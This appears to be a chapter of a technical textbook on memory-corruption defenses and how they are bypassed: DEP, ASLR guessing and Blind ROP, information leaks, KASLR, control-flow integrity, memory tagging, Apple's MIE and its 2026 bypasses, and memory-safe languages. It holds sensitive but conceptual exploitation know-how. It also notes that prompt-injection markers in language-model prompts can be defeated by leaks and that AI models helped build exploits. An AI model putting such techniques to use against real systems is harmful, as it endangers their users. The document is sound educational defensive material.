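A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a program into machine instructions while the program is running. Browsers use one to run web pages' JavaScript at an acceptable speed. The compiler has to write new instructions into memory and then have the processor run them. An attacker does the same in code injection, so page permissions alone can't block the attack without also blocking the compiler.

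A JIT compiler can use pages that are both writable and executable, which violates W^X. It can also write the code first and then switch the page from writable to executable. Andersen and Abella recommended that programs give up write access once they had generated their code. This satisfies the weaker rule, that no page is writable and executable at the same time, but not the stricter rule, that a page that has been writable never becomes executable. An attacker may still be able to alter the code before the switch.

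PaX let users exempt individual programs from its strict rule, but the project said it could not then guarantee which exploits would fail against them. The project also suggested letting a program declare in advance which memory it would make executable. This would keep the exception small, but the program could still add new code to itself while running.

The switch also caused trouble on OpenBSD's 32-bit x86 version, which allowed code to run only below a certain address. Unangst explains in *now or never exec* that when a JIT compiler made part of the heap executable, the executable region grew to include it, and most or all of the heap could become executable.

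Even if the switch works perfectly, an attacker who controls the web page also controls the JavaScript that the compiler translates. Szekeres and colleagues regarded this as more serious than the brief period in which the memory page is writable, because an attacker can write a script that leads the compiler to produce useful gadgets. The compiler then writes those instructions to memory and marks them as executable, as it would for any other script.

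### What DEP removed and what it left

PaX divided what an attacker can do with a memory error into introducing new code, running existing code out of its intended order, and running existing code in its intended order on data the attacker chooses. Strict W^X prevents most of the first kind by stopping the attacker from writing machine instructions into a program's memory and running them, unless the program is exempt or the attacker can get it to load a file containing the new code. Ordinary DEP prevents less. It stops injected code from running directly, as the Morris worm's did, but an attacker may still be able to run that code after a few steps of code reuse.

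Neither version stops an attacker from choosing what the program does. Return-to-libc and return-oriented programming run existing code in an unintended order, and a data-only attack doesn't need to change the order. Microsoft's *Data Execution Prevention*, a reference page for programmers, describes DEP as one more tool and "not intended to be a comprehensive defense against all exploits".

Some critics called non-executable memory pointless because attackers could reuse existing code. PaX replied that by the same reasoning, a defense against code reuse would be pointless too, since attackers could go back to injecting their own code. If a program has both defenses, attackers can't get around one by switching to the other attack. This is a good reply for those two attacks, but it doesn't cover data-only attacks. It also depends on having a working defense against code reuse, which Windows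 XP lacked. Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* (2010) acknowledges that on versions of Windows before Vista, attackers could often find reusable code easily because it was loaded at predictable addresses.

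## Address space layout randomization

To reuse a program's code, an attacker has to know where it is. The return-oriented program above worked only because LOAD was at address 500 and DOUBLE at 620. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) makes such addresses unpredictable by having the operating system place a program's code and data at random positions. An address that is right on the attacker's machine is then probably wrong on the victim's. The attacker can still overwrite the return address but no longer knows what to write there.

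### What the operating system randomizes

The PaX project, which brought strict W^X to Linux, also developed an early version of ASLR. Hovav Shacham, who later devised return-oriented programming, studied it with Page and four other colleagues in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004). They explain that PaX treated a program's memory as three areas: one for the program's own code and variables, one for the heap and the libraries, and one for the main stack. Each time a program started, PaX chose a random offset for each area and added it to the area's normal starting address. Everything in an area moved together, so the distances within it stayed the same.

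Engineers measure this randomness in bits, where n bits give 2^n possible positions. On 32-bit x86 machines, PaX randomized 16 bits of the libraries' addresses, which gave 65,536 positions. It couldn't randomize the lowest 12 bits because they give a byte's place within its 4,096-byte page, and the operating system moves only whole pages. PaX also left the top four bits alone because changing them would have broken up the space that programs need for large blocks of memory.

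Addresses on 64-bit machines have more room. The table compares PaX with figures for later systems from *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025).

| System | Stack | Heap | Libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaX on 32-bit x86 | 24 bits | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| Windows 10 | 19 bits | 24 bits | 19 bits |
| Linux on 64-bit x86 | 22 bits | 13 bits | 28 bits |
| macOS | 16 bits | 14 bits | 16 bits |

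These numbers change between versions. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Binosi, Carminati and colleagues, 2024) measured ASLR on all three current systems and found that the randomness of library addresses on Linux fell significantly after kernel version 5.18. The figure of 28 bits may therefore be too high for newer machines.

The timing of layout changes also matters. Linux chooses a new layout when it starts a program, but if a running program copies itself, the copy keeps the old layout. Windows and macOS have moved their system libraries only when the machine restarts.

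### How many guesses an attacker needs

Suppose one of 2^n positions is correct and the attacker can tell whether a guess was right. If the layout stays fixed between attempts, the attacker can try each position once. The correct position is equally likely to be anywhere in the order of guesses, so the expected number of guesses is the average of the numbers from 1 to 2^n, which is (2^n + 1)/2.

If the layout changes after every attempt, a failed guess rules nothing out, so each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^n and the expected number of guesses is 2^n.

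| Randomness | Fixed layout | New layout each time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 32,768.5 | 65,536 |
| 28 bits | 134,217,728.5 | 268,435,456 |

Changing the layout after every guess adds at most one bit of protection against brute-force guessing, though it means the attacker is no longer certain to succeed. Trying all 65,536 possibilities for a fixed 16-bit layout always finds the right one, but if the layout changes after each guess, there is a 37% chance that 65,536 guesses all fail.

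Both formulas assume that nobody intervenes, but nearly every wrong guess causes a crash. If the defender shuts the program down permanently after five crashes, an attacker facing a fixed layout gets five guesses, which succeed with probability 5 in 65,536, or about 1 in 13,000, with 16 bits, and about 1 in 54 million with 28 bits. Even 16 bits therefore protect a single closely watched server quite well, but an attacker who makes five guesses at each of 13,000 servers can expect to get into about one of them.

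### Sixteen bits against a web server

Shacham and colleagues tested the 16-bit case on the Apache web server with PaX's ASLR and W^X switched on. The current version had no known overflow, so they added one modeled on a bug in an Oracle module. Apache suited the attack because it handled requests in child processes copied from a parent. When a child crashed, the parent replaced it with another copy that had the same layout.

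Each malicious request overwrote the return address with a guess at the location of a library function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the child process and closed the connection immediately, while a correct one made the connection hang for 16 seconds. The delay revealed the library's offset, and therefore the address of every other function in it, so the researchers could then use an ordinary return-to-libc attack.

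"On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization" (Shacham et al., 2004) reports ten runs of an attack that had to guess 16 random bits. The attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds. The paper concludes that on 32-bit machines the only benefit of this kind of randomization is to slow the spread of worms a little. Shacham et al. expected 64-bit machines to solve the problem, since an attacker who had to guess 40 bits was unlikely to go unnoticed. At the average speed of the ten runs, guessing 28 bits would take about ten days and 40 bits about 115 years.

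The PaX developers had recommended combining ASLR with a crash detector, but Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help. An administrator could hardly diagnose the attack in the 216 seconds it took, and a detector that automatically shut down the server would let anyone take it offline by causing crashes. If the detector reacted only to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker could avoid triggering it by making nine guesses a minute. The average attack would then take two and a half days, which a patient attacker could accept.

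*Re* (Eren, 2004), a mailing-list reply, quotes an objection from a developer of grsecurity, a set of Linux security patches that includes PaX. He pointed out that the researchers had apparently attacked over a local network, where connections are about a hundred times faster than over the Internet, and that their Apache accepted 150 connections at once. By chance, the contents of Apache's stack also meant they did not have to guess another 24 bits. He argued that a sensible detector would react after fewer than five crashes, and that an hour offline would cost a shop less than the theft of 100,000 credit card numbers.

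He was right that 216 seconds was a laboratory result, but an attack a hundred times slower would still have taken only six hours on average. The disagreement is therefore about whether someone would notice the crashes and be willing to stop the service, which depends on the people running the server as much as on ASLR. His point about the extra 24 bits is stronger, since many bugs would not have allowed the same shortcut.

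### Guessing one byte at a time

With 28 bits of randomness, guessing a whole address takes over 130 million attempts on average. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) showed that an attacker can sometimes avoid this by guessing the address in pieces.

If a server restarts with the same memory layout after a crash, an attacker can work out secret values in its memory one byte at a time. The attacker overflows a buffer by a single byte, which replaces the byte that follows it. If the new byte differs from the old one, the server will probably crash. If it is the same, the server keeps running. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker finds the right one after about 128 tries on average and then moves on to the next byte. Similarly, a four-wheel padlock has 10,000 combinations, but a thief would need at most 40 tries if each wheel clicked at its correct digit.

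This method recovers the stack canary and then the return address, which shows where the program's code is. Some bytes of a 64-bit address are predictable, which leaves about five to find. Bittau and colleagues report an average of 640 requests on 64-bit Linux, instead of 2^27.

The researchers called the full attack Blind ROP because it also works without a copy of the program. Once the attacker knows roughly where the code is, they send more requests to test addresses there and identify usable instruction sequences by checking whether the server crashes. The researchers tried the attack on the web server nginx, on the database MySQL with an older security library, and on a small server whose code they had not seen. In these tests, it took fewer than 4,000 requests and less than 20 minutes, and about a minute against nginx.

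The attack requires a stack overflow that the attacker can control byte by byte and repeated access to the same machine with the same layout. A server can defeat it by choosing a new layout and canary after every crash, provided that all of its code moves. An attacker who collects the address byte by byte then loses everything learned so far. Shacham and colleagues found that a new layout adds at most one bit of security, but their result concerns an attacker who guesses the whole address at once and learns almost nothing from a failure.

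Delaying each restart helps less against Blind ROP than against guessing the whole address at once. With the 30-second delay that grsecurity proposed, guessing all 28 bits at once would take about 128 years on average, but the 640 requests that reveal the address a byte at a time would take a little over five hours. Bittau and colleagues warned that an attack on a small site might go unnoticed overnight.

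### Why one leaked address is enough

An attacker doesn't have to guess if the program reveals an address. Suppose one function begins 5,000 bytes from the start of a library, and another begins at 7,200 bytes. Anyone with a copy of the library can look up these distances. If an information leak shows that the first function is currently at address 824,200, the library must start at 819,200, and the second function must be at 826,400. The attacker can calculate the address of every other instruction in the library the same way, however many bits of randomness were used to position the library.

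Any defense that depends on a random secret can be defeated if an attacker learns the secret. This includes stack canaries and the random markers that some developers place around untrusted text in a language model's prompt. ASLR is especially exposed because programs store addresses throughout their memory, and the bugs it is supposed to contain often let an attacker read that memory.

The six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that Szekeres and colleagues listed all used an information leak to defeat both DEP and ASLR. In three of them, the attacker overwrote the stored length of a string and then read the string, which made the program return memory beyond the string's real end. The survey lists a single vulnerability for each exploit, so the attackers seem to have used one bug both to learn an address and to take control.

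Five of the six targets could run scripts supplied by the attacker. This helps the attacker because a script on the victim's machine can read the leaked address and immediately calculate the rest of the attack. The exception was ProFTPD, a file server. The attacker corrupted its pointer to a routine status message, so the server sent the leaked memory over the network instead of the message.

A leaked address can also give partial information about other memory areas. Binosi and colleagues found that the positions of some areas are related, so an attacker who learns one address may need far fewer guesses to find another.

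Some researchers responded by shuffling the functions, or even the instructions, inside each library, so that one leaked address reveals much less. But some attacks need only a single function. Also, a script that can use a leak repeatedly can read the shuffled code and build a chain of instructions from it. *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes this technique as a powerful way to reuse code even under fine-grained randomization.

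### Code that does not move

A single module at a fixed address can undo the randomization of all the others, because return-oriented programming needs only enough instruction sequences, and they can all come from one module. In 2013, most Linux distributions randomized the libraries but loaded the main program at a fixed address. Code that can run at any address was about 10% slower on average, according to Szekeres and colleagues, and most developers chose speed. On Windows, some shared libraries were incompatible with ASLR and also stayed at fixed addresses. A thesis also titled *The Illusion of Randomness* identified executable objects at fixed addresses as the most easily exploited weakness it found.

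Even in a fully randomized program, the lowest 12 bits of an instruction's address never change, because the operating system moves whole pages. An attacker who overwrites only the lowest byte of a stored pointer can therefore redirect it to a nearby location without knowing the rest of the address.

### Side channels

A side channel reveals a secret through a side effect of a computation, such as how long it takes, and doesn't require a memory error. The processor keeps recently used page-table entries in a small, fast cache. Other programs can affect that cache and measure the resulting delays, which depend partly on the addresses involved.

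In 2017, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam used delays in the processor's memory management unit to defeat ASLR from JavaScript running in a browser. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers show they can beat address space layout randomization with Javascript* (2017), the weakness affected at least 22 processor architectures. A malicious web page could therefore locate the browser's code before exploiting any bug. Software makers can't easily fix this, because the delays come from hardware features that make every program faster.

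### Randomizing the kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system and has full control of the machine. Kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR) moves the kernel's code and data to new positions each time the machine starts. *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020) reports at most nine bits of randomness in the offset of the Linux kernel's code, or 512 possible positions. But a wrong guess often crashes the whole machine, so an attacker may get only one attempt, with a 1 in 512 chance of success.

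On some processors, KASLR also randomizes several other regions, including the linear map, through which the kernel can reach all of the machine's physical memory in order. The linear map gives each piece of kernel data a second address. An attacker who knows the map's position and the data's location in physical memory can calculate that address with simple arithmetic.

Google Project Zero's *defeating kaslr by doing nothing at all* (2025) reports that an attacker can predict kernel addresses on Google's Pixel phones without a leak. A researcher had found a way to write to any kernel address but did not know which address to use. He discovered that Linux does not randomize the linear map on Arm64, the processor type in most phones. Android's kernel addresses have only 39 bits, and Linux puts the map as low as possible to leave room for memory that might be added while the machine is running.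 Phones rarely gain memory that way, but Android uses the feature to share memory with virtual machines. The Pixel's startup software also put the kernel at the same physical address every time. The researcher could therefore calculate the address of any kernel variable in advance, and it stayed the same after a restart.

This bypass does not help with return-oriented programming, because the processor will not run code through the linear map. It does let an attacker read and change kernel data, which Google Project Zero says kernel attackers more often want to do.

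Many other phones, such as Samsung's S25, put the kernel at a random physical address, but the fixed map still helps an attacker there. The researcher restarted a Samsung S23 before each of 100 runs of a program that claimed about 5 gigabytes of memory. Some physical pages went to the program every time. An attacker could fill such pages with forged kernel data and know in advance where the kernel would see it. The researcher expected the method to be less reliable on a phone that had been running for a while.

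He reported both problems, and the Linux kernel team and the Pixel team both replied that the behavior was intended. The Linux developers could have kept the map random and still allowed for extra memory, but had decided that this was not worth the engineering work. Many of them think side channels have already defeated KASLR, at least against an attacker who can run a program on the device. The researcher had written three years earlier that KASLR no longer worked against such attackers, but he called the developers' attitude regrettably fatalistic. Google's researchers had not yet seen a real attack that used a hardware side channel to bypass KASLR on Android, and the fixed addresses had made his own exploit much simpler. He also considered KASLR important against remote attackers, who can't run their own programs to measure delays.

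ASLR is at most one obstacle among several for local attackers. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) used language models to build 17 Android kernel exploits that worked with kernel ASLR (KASLR) and the other production defenses enabled.

### DEP and ASLR together

Most of the attacks in this section targeted systems with both DEP and ASLR, because each defense is much easier to bypass without the other.

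| Defenses | Easiest attack | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Inject code and jump to it | The address of the injected code, which is often predictable |
| DEP only | Reuse existing code | Addresses that are the same on every machine with that version of the program |
| ASLR only | Inject many copies of the code and jump to one | Roughly where the copies are |
| Both | Reuse existing code | The current address of that code |

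With ASLR alone, an attacker can use heap spraying, which fills a large part of memory with copies of the injected code. If the copies cover a quarter of the possible positions, one guess in four will succeed, even though the attacker knows no exact address. DEP prevents the copies from running because they are in data pages. The attacker then has to reuse the program's own code, which exists in only a few places, at addresses that ASLR has randomized.

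A just-in-time compiler weakens both address randomization and non-executable memory, because a malicious script can make it fill executable pages with many copies of instructions useful to the attacker. A jump to a roughly guessed address is then likely to reach one of the copies. Without such a compiler, the attacker usually needs a leaked address or a module loaded at a fixed address.

Some data-only attacks avoid the combination completely, since an attacker who overflows into a neighboring variable doesn't need to know a single address.

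## Control-flow integrity and memory tagging

Once an attacker learns where a program's code is, ASLR no longer stops them from redirecting the program to any instruction in it. Control-flow integrity (CFI) rules out most of those destinations. The compiler works out where each jump, call and return may go, and the program checks each destination before going there. CFI acts at step 5 of an exploit, when the program uses the altered address, so it can stop return-oriented programming even if the attacker knows the whole memory layout.

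### A graph of permitted transfers

Most jumps and calls are direct, meaning that the instruction itself contains the destination. Attackers can't change these destinations because code pages are read-only. An indirect transfer takes its destination from a register or memory at run time. Returns are indirect, and so are calls through function pointers, which are variables that hold the address of a function. CFI therefore has to check only indirect transfers.

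The permitted transfers form a graph, with stretches of code as points and the transfers as arrows between them. The compiler determines the arrows by estimating which functions each pointer could point to in a correct run. Szekeres and colleagues credit the first CFI system to Martin Abadi and colleagues, who proposed it in 2005. Abadi's system gives each set of destinations an ID number and writes it into the code at every destination in the set, inside an instruction that has no effect. Before an indirect call or return, a few added instructions compare the ID at the destination with the expected one. An attacker who can write only to data can't change the IDs. The system also needs DEP, because otherwise the attacker could inject code that began with a valid ID.

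Suppose a text editor has functions for opening, saving and printing a file, at addresses 1000, 1200 and 1400, all with the ID 7. When the user picks a menu item, the editor stores the address of the matching function and then calls it. If an attacker overwrites the stored address with 1210, to use a few instructions in the middle of the save function, the check finds no ID there and stops the program. If the user chose to open a file and the attacker overwrites 1000 with 1400, the check finds a 7 and the editor prints the file instead. The check limits the attacker to these three functions but doesn't ensure that the editor calls the one the user picked.

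### Coarse and fine policies

A coarse policy uses very few IDs, perhaps one shared by all function starts and another shared by all the places just after a call, where a return could land. This blocks jumps into the accidental instruction sequences in x86 code, but it still lets any indirect call reach any function, including a library function that runs commands. In a large program, an attacker may have thousands of functions to choose from.

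A fine-grained policy gives each call its own set of allowed destinations, but these sets can overlap. Suppose one call may reach functions F and G, and another may reach G and H. If G can carry only one ID, both calls must check for that ID, so F and H must carry it too. The first call can then reach H, which it never does in a correct run.

The compiler's estimate makes the policy looser still. When the compiler can't tell whether a pointer might hold a certain function, it has to permit that function, because a policy that omits a destination the program really uses will halt working software. Szekeres and colleagues called such false alarms unacceptable in production.

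### Returns and shadow stacks

Indirect calls and jumps are known as forward edges, and returns as backward edges. A fixed graph works poorly for returns. If a program calls its text-copying routine from 200 places, the graph must let that routine return to any of them, though only one is correct for any given call.

A shadow stack solves this by keeping a second copy of each return address in protected memory. Each call writes the return address to both stacks, and each return compares the two copies. In the overflow described earlier, the attacker changes the return address to 100, but the shadow stack still has the original address, so the program stops. Unlike a stack canary, a shadow stack does not rely on a secret, and it also catches an attacker who writes straight to the return address.

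A shadow stack can add fairly little overhead even in software. Szekeres and colleagues cite one that slowed a standard set of test programs by less than 6.5%. In 2013 they considered new processor features unrealistic and limited the rest of their survey to defenses that modify existing programs. Intel and Arm later added such processor features. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) combines a shadow stack that ordinary write instructions can't change with a coarse check on calls and jumps. Microsoft's Control Flow Guard works in software and checks only calls.

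| Mechanism | Transfers checked | What the check requires | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Flow Guard | Indirect calls | The destination is on the program's list of valid functions | A call to the wrong function on the list |
| Intel CET, branch tracking | Indirect calls and jumps | The destination begins with a marker instruction | A jump to any other marked place |
| Intel CET, shadow stack | Returns | Both copies of the return address match | Altered calls and jumps |
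| Arm pointer authentication | Returns, and calls through signed pointers | The pointer has a valid signature | A signed pointer copied from a similar context |

An attacker who has taken over part of the kernel could try to edit the list of valid functions or the shadow stack. Windows protects both with a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the kernel. Conference Intel's *How KCFG and KCET Redefine Control Flow Integrity in the Windows Kernel* summarizes a 2025 talk in which the researcher Conor McGarr explained this protection and described known bypasses. One bypass corrupts a table of addresses that a module uses to call functions in other modules.

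### Signed pointers

Pointer authentication protects the stored address instead of keeping a list of destinations. A 64-bit pointer has more bits than an address needs. When the program stores a return address, the processor calculates a short signature from the address, a secret key and a context value, such as the current stack pointer, and puts it in the spare bits. Before the program uses the address, the processor recalculates the signature and checks that it matches. An attacker who overwrites the address doesn't have the key, so the new address will almost certainly have the wrong signature.

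PointGuard, an earlier defense, scrambled every pointer with one key using XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. With a pointer of 12 (1100 in binary) and a key of 10 (1010), the stored value is 6 (0110). An attacker who knows the pointer and reads the stored value can XOR the two to get the key, then forge any pointer in the program. Szekeres and colleagues noted this weakness, though they thought PointGuard failed mainly because it was incompatible with existing software. Pointer authentication uses a cryptographic function, which makes the key harder to recover.

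The signature can still leak. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a September 2025 account of a newer defense, explains that Apple put pointer authentication in its phones in 2018 and that the original version had a timing flaw. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can still affect how long later operations take. On Apple's processors, an attacker could measure these delays to find a valid signature, and trying a wrong signature did not cause a crash.

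### Attacks inside the graph

Even a very precise control-flow graph leaves an attacker some choice. Many programs legitimately run other programs, for example to compress a file, by passing the command as text to a library function. Because the graph allows that call, an attacker who overwrites the text can change which command runs without failing any check. Without a shadow stack, the attacker could also make a common routine return to any of the places the graph allows.

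In 2015, researchers named this misuse of permitted transfers "control-flow bending". A shadow stack prevents an attacker from choosing the return address, but it doesn't protect the text of the command. How much an attacker can do therefore depends on what the program normally does, since a program that never runs commands has no such call to misuse.

### Data-only attacks

A data-only attack changes none of the addresses that CFI checks. In an example from Szekeres and colleagues, a program sets a variable called `isAdmin` to false when an ordinary user logs in, and tests it before doing anything reserved for administrators. An attacker with an ordinary account uses a buffer overflow to change the variable to true. The test then passes, and the program runs the administrator's operations.

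Both outcomes of the test are in the control-flow graph, because a real administrator would take the same path. A CFI check would therefore pass. A shadow stack doesn't help either, because no return address has changed.

Other targets include configuration settings, user identities and cryptographic keys. Szekeres and colleagues point out that whether a variable is critical to security depends on its meaning, which a compiler can't determine, so a defense against data-only attacks has to protect every variable. This adds much more overhead than protecting return addresses. One proposal, data space randomization, scrambles all variables in memory with different keys. It slowed programs by 15% on average in its developers' tests, and the protected programs could not work with unmodified libraries.

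An attacker who can't run arbitrary code but can change a variable can often repeat the change. For example, a server might read messages in a loop and, for each one, add a number to a running total. One variable holds the number and another holds the total's address. If each message can overflow a buffer and overwrite both variables, the attacker can use each message to add a chosen number to a chosen memory location, while the server keeps running its normal loop.

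If the loop also contains operations that copy or compare values, the attacker can send messages that select among them, building something close to a program. Researchers named this technique data-oriented programming in 2016. It resembles return-oriented programming, except that the program's own loop links the operations. It also depends more on luck, because the useful operations must be reachable from a loop the attacker can keep running.

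### How memory tagging works

Because data-only attacks don't break any rule about jumps, a defense has to stop them earlier, when the program reads or writes the wrong memory. Bounds checking does this for spatial errors but was too slow for most C programs. Memory tagging has the processor do a simpler check. Arm published a specification for it, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), in 2019. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI*, Apple's version gives each 16-byte slice of memory a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15. The check works as follows:

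1. The program asks for a block of memory, and the memory manager picks a tag for it.
2. The processor records that tag for every 16-byte slice in the block.
3. The memory manager puts the same tag in the spare bits of the pointer that it gives to the program.
4. Each time the program reads or writes through the pointer, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag.
5. If they differ, the processor blocks the access, and the operating system can stop the program.
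6. When the program frees the block and the memory manager reuses it, the memory gets a new tag.

Suppose a program has a 32-byte buffer at addresses 1600 to 1631, the buffer and its pointer have the tag 5, and the next object starts at 1632 with the tag 11. A write through the pointer succeeds at 1631, but at 1632 the processor compares 5 with 11 and blocks the write. If the program later frees the buffer and the memory manager gives the same memory to another object with the tag 8, a dangling pointer to the old buffer still has the tag 5, so an access through it fails too. The same comparison therefore covers both spatial and temporal errors, and the processor doesn't need to know where any object begins or ends.

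The tags take up 4 bits for every 128 bits of data, about 3% of the tagged memory. Tagging doesn't detect an overflow inside a single object, because the whole object has one tag. In the bank account record described earlier, a long name could still overwrite the balance.

### The chance that tags match

There are only 16 tags, so a bad access sometimes succeeds by chance. If the memory's tag is random and unknown to the attacker, it matches the pointer's tag with probability 1/16. An attack that needs k separate matches, each against a new random tag, succeeds with probability (1/16)^k.

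| Matches needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 16 |
| 2 | 1 in 256 |
| 3 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 4 | 1 in 65,536 |

Guessing four tag matches is as hard as guessing the 16-bit ASLR offset that Shacham and colleagues found on the Apache server. The formula holds only if the matches are independent. Once a pointer's tag matches an object's tag, they keep matching until one of the tags changes, so an attacker can reuse that pointer on that object without further risk.

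Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If an attack needs only one tag match and each attempt faces a fresh tag, 11 attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. An attacker who tries once on each of 1,600 phones can expect about 100 successes and about 1,500 failures, each of which crashes a program and may leave a record. Criminals might accept those failures, but a government spying on a handful of people probably would not, because a crash report could expose both the operation and the bug.

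For some errors, the memory manager can guarantee that the tags won't match. If it always gives neighboring objects different tags, the tag check catches every overflow into the next object. It can also avoid giving reused memory the tag it had just before, so the check always catches a dangling pointer after the first reuse. After the second, the old tag returns with probability 1/15 if the manager chooses at random among the other 15 tags. Whether the check catches a pointer that lands on a distant object still depends on chance.

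All these figures assume the attacker can't learn the tags. The tag is just a few bits of the pointer, so an attacker who can overwrite the whole pointer can set any tag, and one who knows the right tag is certain to match it. Speculative execution can reveal the right tag. If the processor checks tags for instructions it runs speculatively and then discards, and a match takes slightly different time than a mismatch, the attacker can try all 16 tags without causing a crash. Apple cites two research projects, TikTag and StickyTags, that showed this on Google's Pixel phones and used it to bypass tagging in the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel.

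### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It is always on and protects the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Apple offers it on A19, M5 and later processors, so it also covers newer Macs. Google had already offered memory tagging to Android users at high risk of attack, but they had to opt in.

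MIE combines tagging with memory managers that group objects by type. A use-after-free exploit usually needs the attacker's text to land where an object with a function address used to be. If the memory manager keeps text and objects of that type on separate pages, this can't happen. Pages on the iPhone are 16 kilobytes, too large to separate small objects of the same type from one another, so Apple uses tags for those. Limiting the tags to small objects also reduces the number of checks, and so the slowdown.

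Apple considered the original MTE too weak to use as a defense and worked with Arm on an enhanced version, released in 2022. The original could report a bad access some time after it happened, which gave an attacker a brief opening, so Apple uses only the mode that stops the access immediately. The original also did not check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker could overflow from a tagged object into one of those variables without causing a tag mismatch. The enhanced version makes this much harder.

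Apple also tried to keep the tags secret. It designed its processors so that tag values don't affect speculative execution, and its software often reseeds the random number generator that chooses the tags. Spectre variant 1, another type of speculative leak, can reveal tags along with other data. Apple limited what this leak can reach, and estimated that an attacker would typically need 25 or more suitable pieces of code to have a 95% chance of exploiting it.

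Apple had an internal team of attackers work on MIE from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware makers had used against iPhones so that they would work on the new system. Apple shows where MIE stopped six of these chains and says the team could not restore any of them, even by swapping in new bugs. Since real attackers would adapt, the team also chose recent bugs that seemed most likely to survive and listed every way to exploit them. It found that a few kinds of memory corruption were still possible but too unreliable to build on.

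This is stronger evidence than a test against old exploits alone, but Apple ran the tests on its own product and has an interest in the result. Outside evidence supports the narrower part of the claim. Elcomsoft, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, reports that its exploit fails at the first step on a phone with MIE, although it works on other devices with the same version of iOS. The exploit was not built to defeat MIE, so its failure is only weak evidence that MIE would stop attackers who set out to defeat it.

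### Bypasses in 2026

The first public bypass came in May 2026 from Calif, a small security company. Its exploit used two bugs and a data-only attack on the kernel to give an ordinary user full administrator rights on a Mac with an M5 processor and macOS 26.4.1. Calif found the bugs on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview helped with both. Calif said the model found the bugs quickly because they were of familiar kinds, but that getting past MIE took human expertise.

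The two bugs were in software that connects a Mac to shared files on other computers, and both required a connection to a malicious server. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) described them after Apple had fixed them in macOS 26.6. One was a type confusion, in which the kernel treats an object of one type as if it were another. The other was an information leak, in which the kernel returned a block of memory it had never filled, exposing whatever data earlier use had left there.

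Both errors can begin with a memory access that the tags allow. In a type confusion, the pointer may lead to the right live object with the right tag, but the program misinterprets the object's contents. In the leak, the kernel read its own buffer within bounds. This doesn't explain how the exploit passed the checks on later accesses, which Blazakis and colleagues saved for a conference talk in August. They thought the two bugs were an especially powerful pair, so most bugs would probably be less useful to an attacker.

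The Mac exploit needed a user account, whereas the spyware Apple had in mind breaks into phones remotely. In October 2026 Calif moved closer to that case. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) reports that its researchers jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro, removing Apple's software restrictions and gaining full control of the system. The jailbreak survived a restart. A week later they did the same to the new iPhone Duo on the day it went on sale, this time through the messaging apps Signal and iMessage.

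In iOS 27.2, released on 26 October, Apple fixed most of the flaws involved. Calif had not published technical details of the iPhone attack, so outsiders could not tell whether it defeated the tag checks or used bugs that never triggered them. Apple had promised only that MIE would make attacks much more expensive and harder to maintain. A demonstration by a team of specialists shows that an attack is possible, but not how its cost compares with that of attacking an older iPhone.

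## Memory-safe languages

Memory tagging catches an invalid access when the program makes it. A memory-safe language acts earlier, at the first step of an exploit, because ordinary code in the language can't reach memory outside a live object. Java, Python, JavaScript and Rust are memory-safe in this sense, and C and C++ are not. The protection is limited to ordinary code because most memory-safe languages also give programmers a way around the rules.

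Programmers can still get an array index wrong in a memory-safe language, but the language adds the bounds check for them. It also has to ensure that no pointer outlives its object, because bounds checks don't catch temporal errors.

### Garbage collection and ownership

Java, Python and JavaScript free memory automatically. A typical garbage collector starts from the variables a program is using, follows every pointer it finds, and frees the objects it can't reach. This prevents dangling pointers, because the collector never frees an object the program can still reach. But the collector uses processor time and extra memory, and it may pause the program at a bad time, so it is poorly suited to kernels, drivers and firmware. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), Google's account of its use of Rust, describes Java and Kotlin as complements to Android's systems languages, not substitutes for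 them.

Rust has no garbage collector. Each value has an owner, which is usually a variable, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. The compiler checks that the program never uses a reference after the value is gone. It rejects this use-after-free:

```rust
let name = String::from("Alice");
let r = &name;
drop(name);
println!("{}", r);
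```

The first line puts the text on the heap, with `name` as its owner, and the second line borrows it. The third line calls `drop`, which takes ownership of the text and frees it, so the last line would read freed memory. The compiler reports an error at the third line because the last line still uses the reference `r`. Without the last line, the program compiles. A C compiler will compile the equivalent of all four lines, at most with a warning.

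Rust also lets a value have either any number of read-only references or one reference that can change it, but not both at once. Suppose a program keeps a reference to the first item of a growable array and then adds another item to the array. If the array has run out of room, its contents move to a larger block of memory, and the reference still points to the old block. C++ allows this mistake, but Rust's compiler rejects it.

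The compiler makes these checks before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. However, it also rejects some correct programs because it can't prove they are safe. A false alarm from the Rust compiler only takes up some of a programmer's time, while one from control-flow integrity halts software in use.

### What a safe program still relies on

A mistake in the compiler or in the runtime, the support code that a program needs while it runs, can make a correct program break the rules. JavaScript is memory-safe, but the browser engines that run it are largely written in C++, so a malicious script can exploit a memory error in the engine. Carlini and colleagues used bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine to test how well Claude Mythos Preview writes exploits.

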